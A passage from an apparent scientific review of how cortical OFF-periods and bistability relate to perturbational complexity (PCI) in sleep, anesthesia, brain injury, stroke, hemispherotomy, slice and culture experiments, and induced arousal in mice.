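If longer silences lower complexity by themselves, trials with longer silences should also score lower within a single state. Cavelli and colleagues could test this because activity just before a pulse partly predicted how long the neurons then stayed silent.

In wakefulness and REM sleep, silences tended to be shorter when theta power, the strength of a rhythm between 5 and 9 Hz in the hippocampus, had been high in the second before the pulse. The length of the silence differed significantly between the fifth of trials with the weakest theta and the fifth with the strongest only in REM sleep.

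In NREM sleep, trials with more cortical silence in the half second before the pulse tended to have a shorter silence after it. This relationship was significant in mice and a trend in rats. Adaptation could explain this. In the one-switch model with b = 0.8, adaptation is only about 0.1 right after a silence. A pulse that would normally silence the network then raises adaptation to only 0.5, and the network keeps firing.

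PCIst did not differ between the two groups of trials in any of these comparisons. Cavelli and colleagues suggest that the silences differed too little in length to affect it. Even the NREM trials with the shortest silences had longer silences than the waking trials with the longest silences.

The test was also not very sensitive. Averaging 20 trials, a fifth of 100, leaves 22% of the background activity, compared with 10% after averaging all 100. PCIst becomes less reliable as more background remains, and the rat comparisons included only five or six animals. The result therefore does not rule out an effect of duration, but it does not support the idea that each extra millisecond of silence lowers the score.

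### How the thalamus may restart the waking cortex

*Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (Claar, Rembado and colleagues, 2023) reported an even longer silence in waking animals. The researchers placed 30 EEG electrodes on each mouse's skull and inserted up to three Neuropixels probes into the cortex and thalamus. The mice were head-fixed but could rest or run on a wheel. They received up to 120 electrical pulses while awake and the same pulses again under isoflurane. Across 31 sessions in 24 mice, PCIst averaged 45.5 in wakefulness and 16.5 under isoflurane, and was lower under isoflurane in every session.

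When the pulse reached the deep layers of the cortex in an awake mouse, nearby neurons fired within 25 ms, fell silent for about 125 ms and then fired strongly again. Connected parts of the thalamus went through the same sequence, with a silence of about 75 ms. The EEG showed two main waves, one at about 25 ms and another at about 180 ms, when the cortical neurons were firing again.

The order of firing suggests that the thalamus helped to restart the cortex. After the pulse, cortical neurons fired first, at about 4 ms, and thalamic neurons followed at about 11 ms. After the silence, thalamic neurons resumed first, at about 148 ms, and cortical neurons followed at about 184 ms. The thalamic neurons often resumed with rapid bursts of spikes, which are typical of thalamic cells that have been hyperpolarized for a while.

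The second EEG wave was larger on trials when more thalamic neurons burst. The correlation was significant in all 13 mice tested and averaged about 0.5, so bursting accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the wave's size. Claar and colleagues infer that signals passing from cortex to thalamus and back produce the late part of the response. This is plausible, but they did not block the thalamus to see whether the late part disappeared. The cortex might instead have restarted by itself, with the thalamic bursts only strengthening its activity.

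The recordings from rats are a further reason for caution. In the few rats where Cavelli and colleagues recorded enough thalamic neurons, the thalamus resumed firing before the cortex in NREM sleep, when PCIst was low. In wakefulness, they saw no clear thalamic rebound. The two research groups stimulated different areas in different species, and the rats could move freely. Movement may matter, because thalamic bursts were also less common when the mice ran.

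In eight mice with enough running trials, PCIst was 55.2 at rest, 39.9 during running and 14.0 under isoflurane. The silence and the rebound were strongest at rest, weaker during running and absent under isoflurane. Resting mice therefore had both the strongest silence and the highest scores, the opposite of what we would expect if silence alone lowered complexity. PCIst can also vary considerably among waking animals, since it was lower during running than at rest, though there is no reason to think that a running mouse is less conscious than a resting one.

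A pause in firing is harder to detect under isoflurane because neurons fire so little. Cortical neurons fired about 3.5 times per second at rest but only 1.1 times per second under isoflurane, so a typical neuron would fire 0.14 spikes in an ordinary 125 ms stretch. Still, the bistability account would predict a deep, clear OFF-period under anesthesia, and none appeared. The low scores under isoflurane may have more to do with weak activity and a missing thalamic response than with OFF-periods.

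### Stimulating different layers

In waking mice, Claar and colleagues also found a higher average PCIst after pulses to the deep layers (52.7) than after pulses to the superficial ones (35.6). A superficial pulse still made nearby neurons fire and then fall silent, but the silence was shorter, and a strong rebound seldom followed. The second EEG wave was missing, and only about 5% of thalamic neurons changed their firing, compared with 38% after a deep pulse.

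The results of both rat studies depended on the depth of stimulation. In six of the rats studied by Arena and colleagues, waking PCIst rose steeply with the depth of the stimulating electrode, although most of the electrodes were in layers 2 and 3. The same was true under ketamine but not under propofol or sevoflurane. Cavelli and colleagues stimulated several depths in each of four rats and found consistent differences between sleep and wakefulness only when they stimulated the middle and deep layers. The most superficial pulses evoked small responses or none.

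Deep layers contain the cells that project to the thalamus, so a deep pulse can activate the loop between cortex and thalamus more directly. It may also excite more neurons. In the mice, about three times as many cortical neurons responded to deep pulses as to superficial ones.

Magnetic stimulation evokes complex responses in awake people even though it acts mainly on superficial cortex. Its electric field covers a much larger area than a wire electrode's. But animal studies that stimulate different layers are hard to compare, and a low score in a waking animal may mean only that the pulse missed the cells that could have spread its effects.

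### Duration, spread and recovery

OFF-periods could still lower complexity given these results, but their occurrence alone is not enough. Their length may matter, since silences in the rats lasted about twice as long in NREM sleep as in wakefulness. However, there is unlikely to be a fixed length above which silences lower complexity. The waking mice had complex responses despite silences of about 125 ms, longer than the 80 ms average in the sleeping rats, although the exact numbers are not comparable because the studies measured silence differently.

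How far the silence spreads may matter more. In the waking mice, an average of only 10% of the neurons recorded outside the stimulated area fired significantly less between 25 and 150 ms after a deep pulse. In the anesthetized rats, high-frequency suppression appeared at most electrodes. If a silence stays local, the rest of the network may preserve the trace of the pulse. Pigorini and colleagues proposed this to explain why some contacts in awake patients stayed phase-locked despite suppression.

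A well-timed thalamic burst could also help to preserve the deterministic response by restarting cortical neurons before chance fluctuations do, as the brief outside input does in the one-switch model. Their renewed firing would then still be part of that response. The second EEG wave was still visible after averaging over many trials, so its timing must have been fairly consistent.

The rebound may also raise PCIst simply because an averaged signal that rises, falls and rises again contains more state transitions than one that rises only once. Part of the higher score in resting mice could therefore come from one large, repeatable late wave rather than from richer interactions among many areas. Removing the rebound while leaving the rest of the network active would help to distinguish the two explanations.

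Recordings of spontaneous activity give some idea of how OFF-periods affect firing patterns without a pulse. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* (González, Cavelli and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 1,600 neurons from 15 rats. The study divided each recording into 50-millisecond steps and measured how often the whole population returned to a similar pattern of firing. Patterns repeated more often in slow-wave sleep than in wakefulness or REM sleep, and most of the repetition coincided with silence. After the silent periods were removed from the data, activity in sleep was about as complex as in wakefulness.

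Sleeping neurons therefore seem able to produce varied activity between silences. Consistent with this, fast activity returned after an OFF-period in people, but it was no longer phase-locked to the pulse. Spontaneous complexity can thus recover without the deterministic response. Cutting silence out of a recording also cannot show what the neurons would have done if they had never fallen silent. González and colleagues addressed that question only in a model network, where silencing just some of the neurons was enough to reproduce the loss of complexity seen in sleep.

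## OFF-periods after brain injury

Healthy waking animals can give complex responses even when a pulse briefly silences part of their cortex. Many patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS) are awake and have an active cortex, but a pulse evokes a response as simple as in deep sleep. Rosanova and colleagues tested whether OFF-periods could explain these simple responses, using the measures of suppression and phase locking that Pigorini and colleagues had applied to sleep.

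### Sleep-like responses in patients with open eyes

The researchers applied magnetic pulses to the frontal or parietal cortex of 16 UWS patients and 20 healthy people, all awake with their eyes open. Eight of the healthy people also received pulses to the parietal cortex during stage N3 sleep. The researchers used brain scans to keep the coil away from damaged tissue and paused to rouse any patient who became drowsy. The electric field at the cortex was about as strong in patients as in healthy people, so weaker stimulation cannot explain the patients' simpler responses.

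Every patient responded with a slow wave and high-frequency suppression at every stimulated site, whereas no healthy person did so while awake. The patients' slow waves were about as large, and the suppression about as strong, as in the healthy sleepers.

| Measure | Healthy, awake | Healthy, N3 | UWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of suppression | No suppression | 127 ms | 103 ms |
| End of phase locking, parietal pulses | 248 ms | 168 ms | 167 ms |
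| End of phase locking, frontal pulses | 248 ms | – | 188 ms |
| Time when PCI stopped growing | 272 ms | – | 197 ms |
| Range of PCI | 0.32–0.64 | – | 0.13–0.30 |

The patients' phase locking ended about as early as in sleep, and their PCI stopped growing about 75 ms earlier than in healthy waking people. The real difference may be larger, because PCI covers only about 300 ms and the healthy responses were still becoming more complex near the end of that period.

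Across the patients' recordings, PCI stopped growing later when the suppression reached its deepest point later (R² = 0.46) and when phase locking ended later (R² = 0.56). The correlation with phase locking is partly expected, because PLF and PCI both depend on activity that repeats from trial to trial. The correlation with suppression is more informative because suppression was measured from single-trial power, which does not depend on this repetition. However, both correlations could also arise if some patients' brains responded more slowly, which would delay all three events.

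Phase locking ended roughly when suppression was deepest. Fast activity is so weak then that its phase would be hard to measure even if the pulse still influenced it. The best evidence that activity returns without its link to the pulse therefore still comes from depth-electrode recordings in sleeping people, in which fast power recovered but phase locking did not.

The suppression appeared whether or not the EEG showed slow waves just before the pulse. This fits the simulations by Cattani and colleagues, in which a pulse silenced networks that rarely fell silent by themselves.

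### One patient who recovered

Rosanova and colleagues followed one of the 16 patients, Patient 16, for a month. They made the first recording 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation, when the patient had just come out of a coma and met the criteria for UWS. Within about two weeks, the patient became minimally conscious and then emerged from that state. Over the three recordings, the suppression weakened, phase locking lasted longer and PCI rose into the range of conscious people.

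Comparing recordings from one person avoids the many differences between patients and healthy volunteers. But other things can change in the weeks after a coma. For example, swelling may go down, and traces of sedatives may have remained at the first recording. The case shows that the sleep-like response can disappear as consciousness returns, but not which change came first or whether one caused the other.

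### The patients outside the study

The researchers selected all 16 patients from the low-scoring group in Casarotto's 2016 study, so every patient had a PCI below 0.31 by design. The researchers found suppression in all 16. The low-scoring UWS patients in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* also had slow, stereotyped responses.

Because of this selection, Rosanova's study cannot show that all UWS involves OFF-periods. About half of the UWS patients in the 2016 study fell outside the low-scoring group, including nine who scored in the range of conscious people. If OFF-periods cause low PCI, these nine should show little suppression, or suppression that leaves the later response intact. Comparing the low-scoring patients with these nine would have been a stronger test than comparing them with healthy people, who also differ in having no brain injury.

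Another 13 patients in the 2016 study did not respond to the pulse at all. Rosanova and colleagues note that magnetic pulses always evoke a significant response in UWS patients except in severe post-anoxic cases, in which the brain was deprived of oxygen, for example during a cardiac arrest. Ziemann and colleagues also warn that stimulating severely damaged cortex may produce no EEG response.

A PCI of zero in such a patient does not indicate bistability, because an OFF-period follows a burst of firing and there is no sign of that burst here. The distinction matters for prognosis, since bistable neurons, unlike dead ones, could in principle return to normal activity. PCI alone does not clearly separate these cases, but the averaged response does, because it contains a large slow wave when the neurons are bistable and almost nothing when they are dead.

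### How an injury could make intact cortex bistable

The coil was over tissue that looked intact on the scans, so the damage must have affected that tissue from a distance. Rosanova and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen.

Violent movement of the head can tear long nerve fibers throughout the brain, including those that carry arousal signals up from the brainstem. The cortex would then receive less of the acetylcholine and norepinephrine that normally suppress its potassium currents. In the one-switch model, this would raise b, the strength of adaptation, and so make the network more likely to fall silent after a pulse.

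Torn or cut fibers between cortical areas could have a similar effect without any change in adaptation. Neurons that lose part of their excitation from other areas are easier to silence. The model represents this loss by a lower w, the strength with which active neurons excite one another. If w falls from 1 to 0.5 while b stays at its wake-like value of 0.3, the network still fires continuously without a pulse, because adaptation settles at 0.3 and firing stops only above 0.6. A pulse that adds 0.4 now raises adaptation to 0.7 and silences the network until adaptation falls to 0.1, which takes about 195 ms.

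Cutting the white matter under a patch of cortex removes most of its input. Rosanova and colleagues cite animal recordings in which pyramidal cells in such patches changed from steady firing to bursts separated by silence. The loss of connections can also shift the balance from excitation toward inhibition, so that a pulse recruits enough inhibitory neurons to stop the firing. Researchers have found excess inhibition near tissue damaged by stroke, and it may affect all of the remaining cortex after severe injuries at many sites in the brain.

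Rosanova and colleagues think brain injury can also make the cortex more bistable through its effects on the thalamus. Damage to the circuits that connect the cortex, the striatum (a structure deep in the brain) and the thalamus can leave thalamic cells hyperpolarized. These cells then excite the cortex less, and they respond to input with a burst of spikes followed by a long silence. However, thalamic bursts do not always make the cortex more bistable, since in Claar's resting mice they accompanied a complex late response.

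A magnetic pulse could engage any of these mechanisms, so the evoked response does not show which one is responsible, but the location of the damage gives some indication. Tscherpel, Mustin and colleagues (2024), in *Local Neuronal Sleep after Stroke*, stimulated the motor cortex on the injured side in 40 conscious patients within two weeks of a first stroke. In a quarter of them, the pulse evoked a slow wave with high-frequency suppression. These patients' lesions were no larger than the others', but lesion maps indicated more damage to fibers of the pedunculopontine nucleus, part of the brainstem's arousal system. The connections between the motor areas and the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, were also more severely damaged. These results are compatible with both the arousal route and the thalamic one.

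### A disconnected hemisphere

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, lets researchers study cortex that has lost nearly all of its input. Surgeons disconnect the diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Seizures can then no longer spread, and the patient relies on the other hemisphere.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analyzed scalp EEG from 10 awake children before and after such surgery. The surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The postoperative recordings were made seven months to almost three years after the operation. The researchers excluded stretches with epileptic discharges.

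After surgery, slow activity below 2 Hz increased over the disconnected cortex in all 10 children. The researchers also measured how steeply power fell from low to high frequencies, because this slope becomes steeper in deep sleep. The slope over the disconnected cortex was between those of sleep stages N2 and N3 in 44 healthy children, while the slope over the other hemisphere was closest to that of wakefulness.

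In children who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected, the two hemispheres lost their connections to each other. Only the disconnected hemisphere also lost its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and only its activity slowed significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. This inference is reasonable, although the disconnected hemisphere was already diseased and slightly slower before surgery. The operation also cuts thalamic and arousal fibers together, so it cannot show which loss matters more.

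Activity in the isolated cortex differed from natural NREM sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster rhythm that the thalamus generates. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the thalamus normally synchronizes slow waves and helps to start each up-state, which would explain why the waves were smaller and longer without it.

The study shows that disconnected cortex produces slow waves for years. The researchers did not apply any pulses, so it does not show that a pulse would trigger an OFF-period there, end phase locking early or give a low PCI. Slow activity in the background EEG is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found that PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in all their minimally conscious patients,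 including those whose spontaneous EEG was mostly slow. Colombo and colleagues name magnetic stimulation as a useful next step.

They also consider whether the isolated hemisphere might have experiences of its own, and provisionally conclude that awareness there is probably absent or reduced. Asking the child can't settle the question, because the isolated hemisphere has no connection to speech or movement and anything the child reports comes from the other hemisphere.

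### Local silence in conscious people

Neurologists have known about slow waves near brain lesions for almost a century. Colombo and colleagues note that William Grey Walter introduced the term "delta waves" for them, long before it became associated with deep sleep. In *Sleep-like cortical dynamics during wakefulness and their network effects following brain injury* (2024), Massimini, Corbetta and colleagues argue that these waves are a sign of sleep-like activity in an awake brain.

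*Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury* (2020) tested this with magnetic pulses in 30 conscious patients with chronic injuries from blocked blood vessels, bleeding or physical trauma. Pulses to the cortex around a lesion evoked slow waves and OFF-periods, and the response was less complex than in the opposite hemisphere, where it was typical of wakefulness.

In *Unresponsive or just asleep?*, a commentary on the study, Krone and Vyazovskiy (2020) point out that a severely impaired group with damage below the cortex had no sleep-like responses at any of several cortical sites. Severe disability alone therefore does not produce these responses. Krone and Vyazovskiy also warn against equating slow waves with sleep, because similar activity occurs when the brain's blood supply drops and even in cell cultures. Near a lesion, such activity might be a harmless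 by-product, an obstacle to recovery or a form of protection.

Tscherpel's results seem to conflict with those from the group with deeper damage. Her patients' strokes overlapped most in fibers and structures below the cortex, yet ten patients had sleep-like responses. Timing may explain the difference, because she tested patients within two weeks of their strokes, and the slow waves had disappeared some months later. The choice of stimulation site may also matter, because a deep lesion cuts off some cortical areas and spares others.

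A small lesion can also affect brain tissue well beyond its edge. In *Focal lesions induce large-scale percolation of sleep-like intracerebral activity in awake humans*, Russo, Pigorini and colleagues recorded from inside the brains of awake people after small ablations had destroyed a little tissue. Slow waves like those in the same people's sleep appeared mostly near the lesion, but some traveled up to 60 mm along particular long-range connections.

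Local bistability can push a conscious person's PCI below the usual cutoff. Among Tscherpel's patients with slow waves, the average PCI was 0.31, and seven patients scored lower, in the range of unconscious people. But the cutoff applies to a person's highest score from several recordings, and the study stimulated only the motor cortex on the injured side. If the stimulated area falls silent before it can engage the rest of the brain, the score will be low even if the rest is working well.

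### What changes as stroke patients recover

Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues followed 12 stroke patients through rehabilitation (*Reduction of sleep-like perilesional slow waves and clinical evolution after stroke*, 2025). They stimulated cortex within 2 cm of the lesion and the matching area in the other hemisphere, on average about three months after the stroke and again about three months later. They calculated PCIst from only the four electrodes nearest the coil, so these scores measure local complexity and are not comparable with the usual PCIst scores.

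| Measure | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wave near the lesion (µV) | 880 | 667 |
| Change in fast power near the lesion (dB) | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Local PCIst near the lesion | 11.62 | 14.01 |
| Local PCIst, other hemisphere | 18.55 | 17.80 |
| Stroke severity (higher is worse) | 7.16 | 4.33 |

Near the lesion, the slow wave shrank, the suppression disappeared on average and complexity (PCIst) rose, closing about a third of the gap with the other hemisphere, where nothing changed significantly. Patients tended to improve more if their slow waves shrank more (ρ = 0.62) or their PCIst rose more (ρ = −0.68, negative because a falling severity score means improvement).

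The change in suppression did not correlate with improvement (ρ = −0.18), even though suppression is central to the bistability account. However, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with only 12 patients. All the patients received rehabilitation and there was no untreated group, so the study cannot separate the effects of therapy from natural recovery.

When Tscherpel and colleagues repeated their test more than three months after the stroke, the slow waves had disappeared, and every patient in the slow-wave group now had a PCI above 0.31. But high-frequency suppression was about as strong as before, and phase locking near the coil was still short. Source estimates suggested that the activity was again spreading to other areas.

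A conscious person can therefore have local suppression, brief local phase locking and a complex overall response at the same time. Similarly, the responses of the rats under ketamine stayed fairly complex despite deep suppression. This suggests that a local OFF-period lowers PCI only if it also prevents varied responses in the rest of the network. However, the group was small, so the researchers may have missed some weakening of the suppression.

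Patients with early slow waves also recovered less movement than equally impaired patients without them. This counts against the idea that the waves mainly help the brain repair itself, though they might still be protective in the first hours or days.

### How widespread must bistability be?

People with OFF-periods around a lesion are conscious, so a bistable patch of cortex is not enough to abolish consciousness. In patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS), Rosanova and colleagues found OFF-periods at every site they tested, in the front and back of the brain. The obvious explanation is that people lose consciousness when bistability is widespread.

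The evidence that OFF-periods are "widespread" is limited. The group analysis used 24 recordings from 16 patients, with one site stimulated in half of the patients and two in the rest. Magnetic pulses also act mainly on superficial cortex. A patient could therefore have a region that still responds normally but the coil never reached.

The children with a disconnected hemisphere are awake and conscious even though, as far as scalp EEG can show, that entire hemisphere has sleep-like activity. The amount of affected cortex therefore cannot be all that determines whether a patient is conscious. In these children, the disconnected hemisphere can no longer affect the healthy one. A bistable hemisphere that was still connected might do more harm, because it would respond to signals from the healthy side with silence or badly timed activity.

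*E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a frontal lobe injury in whom magnetic pulses triggered slow waves while he was awake. The waves spread from front to back across his right hemisphere and into the left frontal lobe. If each wave silenced the cortex it crossed, he stayed conscious despite large, brief interruptions in cortical activity. But a slow wave recorded at the scalp does not prove that neurons stopped firing, and one case cannot show how common such responses are.

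These findings fit the idea that consciousness depends more on whether enough connected cortex can keep responding than on the total area that falls silent. They are also consistent with some regions mattering more than others. Testing many sites in the same patients, including minimally conscious ones, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If extent is decisive, the number of bistable sites should predict a patient's state regardless of their location, but if certain regions are decisive, a few sites should predict it better than the total.

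## What happens when silence is removed or imposed

Sleep, anesthesia and brain injury each change the cortex in many ways at once, so low perturbational complexity in these states does not prove that OFF-periods are the cause. Stronger evidence would come from changing the cortex's tendency to fall silent and as little else as possible. Researchers have come closest to this in slices of cortex, where they can add a drug while keeping the tissue, electrodes and stimulation pulse the same.

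### Drugs that make a slice resemble waking cortex

In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks* (2017), D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues placed 16 electrodes on slices of ferret visual cortex and stimulated layer 5 with 15 pulses, about 10 seconds apart. They calculated a slice version of PCI, called sPCI, from the firing of neurons near each electrode. sPCI uses the same compression and entropy correction as PCI, but its values can't be compared with PCI values, and a high sPCI is not evidence that a slice is conscious.

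Untreated slices produced a slow oscillation, and each pulse evoked an up-state followed by a long down-state. Phase locking lasted 0.25 seconds on average and ended earlier at electrodes where the down-state began earlier. The sPCI stopped growing at about the same time.

The researchers then added norepinephrine and carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, to weaken the potassium currents that silence neurons. Irregular activity at 2 to 3 Hz replaced the slow oscillation. A pulse now evoked a burst of firing, then a dip lasting less than 0.25 seconds, then further waves for up to two seconds. Phase locking lasted 0.79 seconds longer than in untreated slices, and sPCI rose by 79%.

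Because these drugs also make neurons more excitable, the researchers tested kainate as a control. Kainate excites neurons through glutamate receptors and has little effect on potassium channels.

| Measure | Slow oscillation | Norepinephrine and carbachol | Kainate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| Firing rate (up-states of the slow oscillation = 1) | 1 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| Irregularity of spontaneous firing (slow oscillation = 1) | 1 | 1.39 | 1.71 |
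| sPCI | 0.103 | 0.184 | 0.117 |

The wiring of the slice is the same during the slow oscillation and under norepinephrine and carbachol. A slice has no thalamus or brainstem, so the rise in complexity must come from the drugs' effect on local cortex. Kainate serves as a control for excitability. It raised firing more than norepinephrine and carbachol did and also abolished the slow oscillation, but sPCI hardly changed. Under kainate, firing paused only briefly after a pulse, but it did not resume at a consistent time. Abolishing spontaneous slow waves and shortening the silence are therefore not enough to make the response complex.

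D'Andola and colleagues conclude that kainate had no effect on how long the pulse influenced the slice, but they measured phase locking for 0.51 seconds with kainate, about twice as long as in untreated slices. In 21 slices from prefrontal, motor and somatosensory cortex, kainate did raise sPCI, though less than norepinephrine and carbachol did. Excitability seems to contribute to complexity in some areas but not to explain the whole effect.

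Besides weakening potassium currents, norepinephrine and carbachol alter the h-current, which activates when a neuron is hyperpolarized. Destexhe and colleagues attribute part of the rise in complexity to this change. Blocking one current at a time would show more precisely which currents contribute to the rise.

The untreated slice is also an extreme case of bistability. Its up-states lasted 0.3 seconds and its down-states almost five, so it was active only about 6% of the time. It resembles the one-switch model with strong adaptation and weak input, which stays silent until something triggers it. A pulse usually triggered firing in these slices, whereas in a sleeping person it often interrupts firing that is already under way.

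### Less inhibition, less complexity

In *Impact of GABA-A and GABA-B Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) found that blocking inhibition made the response less complex. One might have expected a longer and more complex response, because inhibition can start an OFF-period, as Zucca and colleagues showed in mice.

The experiments used ferret slices in two states, the slow oscillation and a desynchronized state produced with norepinephrine, carbachol, a slightly cooler bath and less calcium. In 20 slices, mean sPCI was 0.103 in the slow oscillation and 0.141 in the desynchronized state. The experiments then blocked GABA-A receptors with gabazine or GABA-B receptors with CGP 55845, in increasing doses.

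| Receptors blocked | Starting from the slow oscillation | Starting from the desynchronized state |
|---|---|---|
| GABA-A (fast inhibition) | sPCI fell; up-states became shorter and more intense | sPCI fell, at the highest dose to below its level in the slow oscillation |
| GABA-B (slow inhibition) | sPCI fell; up-states became longer and more regular | sPCI tended to fall, but not significantly |

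Without fast inhibition, neurons excite one another with little restraint. Activity crosses the slice quickly and many neurons fire together, so the grid contains a short burst that looks much the same at every electrode. Intense firing also activates more potassium current, which deepens the silence that follows. In the desynchronized slices, gabazine brought back slow, synchronized activity even though norepinephrine and carbachol were still in the bath. This may be because, with less inhibition, the same pulse excites the neurons as much as a stronger one would. In the one-switch model, even the wake-like network falls silent after a strong enough pulse.

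Blocking GABA-B receptors prolonged the up-states, but pronounced down-states still followed because other processes, such as potassium currents, later stopped the firing.

The result for GABA-B in the desynchronized state is uncertain. The experiment included only seven slices, and the fall in scores at the highest dose was not quite significant (P = 0.072). Scores after the drug also did not differ significantly from those in the slow oscillation. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues suggest that GABA-B receptors matter less in this state because the inhibitory cells that activate them seldom fire intensely enough.

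They could weaken inhibition in the slices but not strengthen it, so they explored stronger inhibition in a simulated sheet of 2,500 neurons. Starting from the slow oscillation, they varied the strength of GABA-A inhibition:

| GABA-A inhibition in the simulation | sPCI |
|---|---|
| Reduced by 20% | 0.05 |
| Unchanged | 0.08 |
| Increased by 20% | 0.10 |
| Increased by 90% | 0.09 |

With slightly stronger inhibition, neurons fired less during up-states and so built up less of the potassium current that silences them. Down-states became shorter and the network less synchronized. With much stronger inhibition, waves of activity stayed local. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues conclude that complexity is highest at an intermediate level of inhibition.

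The simulation supports the lower side of this peak better than the upper side, where the fall from 0.10 to 0.09 is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.02 in the second value. The simulated pulse also excited every neuron at once, so it could not test how well activity spreads from one stimulated site.

Some separate evidence suggests that too much inhibition shortens responses. In a rat experiment described by Kordas, high concentrations of isoflurane reduced the thalamus's sustained response to whisker movement to a brief one, and a locally applied GABA-A blocker restored the sustained response in most neurons. The same kind of drug can therefore help or harm, depending on how much inhibition was already present. However, the experiment measured how long single neurons responded, and a longer response is not necessarily more complex.

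### Neurons without the cortex's wiring

Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, tried a similar manipulation in neurons that had lost their original connections. They separated cortical cells from rat embryos and grew them for five to seven weeks on a grid of 59 recording electrodes. The cells formed networks that lacked the layers and columns of cortex. These networks spontaneously fired in slow, synchronized bursts.

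Carbachol broke up the bursts and reduced slow activity without changing the average firing rate. A measure of spontaneous complexity, based on how much information different groups of electrodes share, rose by about 130%. PCI, which measures the complexity of the response to a pulse, rose much less, by 22% across nine cultures. Without one unusual culture, the rise was 11% and no longer significant (P = 0.067). PCI calculated from slow voltage changes instead of spikes did not change significantly.

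They had reason to exclude that culture, because the correction for entropy may have inflated its PCI. The PCI rose sharply while the entropy of the grid fell, but the response did not look more complex. Suppressing slow synchronized bursts therefore raised PCI slightly at most.

Colombi and colleagues suggest that the cultures lacked the feedback loops and strong local connections needed for a long, varied response. This would explain the contrast with slices, which keep much of their original wiring. But the drugs also differed. The cultures received no norepinephrine, and their carbachol was 40 times as concentrated as the slices'. Carbachol also weakened the cultures' first response to the pulse at more than half of the electrodes. A fairer comparison would use the same mixture of drugs in both preparations and check whether the silence after each pulse had disappeared.

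### OFF-periods imposed on awake mice

The reverse experiment creates OFF-periods in cortex that would otherwise keep firing. In *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025) did this with light. In some mice, the light activated inhibitory neurons that contain the peptide somatostatin, a class that includes Martinotti cells. In others, it inhibited the excitatory neurons directly.

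The researchers kept the mice awake for five hours by giving them new objects to explore. During the last half hour, they flashed light on a patch of cortex in one hemisphere for 80 to 180 milliseconds at a time, one to three times per second. Nearly all the neurons they recorded there fell silent during the flashes, and slow waves appeared on that side while the mice stayed awake.

When the mice later slept, slow waves were weaker in the treated patch than in the matching patch on the other side, as if the treated patch needed less sleep. Suppressing firing for longer stretches, without rapid alternation between activity and silence, did not have this effect. In another experiment, mice that were kept awake for an hour while receiving flashes over both hemispheres remembered a floor texture about as well as mice that had been allowed to sleep.

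Driessen and colleagues measured sleep need, molecular signs of synaptic strength and memory, but not the complexity of the response to a pulse, so the experiment does not show whether imposed OFF-periods lower PCI. But it shows that an animal can stay awake and active with frequent OFF-periods in part of its cortex, which agrees with the findings in conscious stroke patients.

Driessen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which blocking norepinephrine in awake animals was enough to cause local OFF-periods in the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch. This complements the slice results, in which adding norepinephrine and carbachol reduced bistability.

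### Waking an animal by stimulating its brain

Rousing the whole animal also removes OFF-periods. The study *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* used light to activate cells in the ventromedial thalamus of four sleeping mice. These cells project to the outermost layer of much of the cortex. Stimulating them abolished slow waves and OFF-periods, and the mice woke within 10 seconds in more than 80% of cases.

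Whether thalamic stimulation causes arousal depends on which nucleus is stimulated. In the experiments that Mao reviews, stimulating a nucleus that projects mainly to the touch area did not wake mice. In monkeys, stimulating the centrolateral nucleus, which projects to frontal and parietal cortex, caused arousal, but stimulating a nucleus connected mainly to prefrontal cortex did not. Stimulation seems to work only if it affects the cortex broadly.

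Mao then tested whether activating cortical neurons directly would be enough, using mice whose excitatory neurons fire in response to light:

| State before stimulation | Effect of stimulating the cortex |
|---|---|
| NREM or REM sleep | The mice always woke |
| Coma-like state after a drug silenced part of the midbrain | At 4–5 pulses per second, mice righted themselves or tried to in all parietal experiments and 80% of prefrontal ones |
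| Deep anesthesia with sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine | Parietal stimulation reduced slow waves, but no mouse righted itself |

The cortex can therefore help restore wakefulness even when the brainstem's arousal system is impaired. But these experiments do not show that removing OFF-periods was the decisive step, because the same stimulation also woke mice from REM sleep, in which the cortex already behaves much as it does in wakefulness. A higher PCI after waking would also add little to what the usual comparison between sleep and wakefulness already shows.

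The anesthetized mice offer a better test, because parietal stimulation reduced their slow waves while the drugs stayed the same and the mice remained unresponsive. Measuring complexity before and after such stimulation would show whether complexity rises when slow waves weaken.

Arousal can also start deeper in the brain. In *Anesthetic State-Dependent Bidirectional Control of States of Consciousness*, researchers activated a group of excitatory midbrain neurons in seven mice under sevoflurane. All seven moved, four righted themselves and two walked. Fast cortical activity increased and burst suppression decreased, but neither change measures how complex the response to a pulse would be.

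### Treatments for patients

A treatment that reduces bistability might restore complex responses in patients whose cortex is intact but prone to OFF-periods. Rosanova's Patient 16 regained complex responses as the suppression weakened, but this observation of recovery did not test a treatment.

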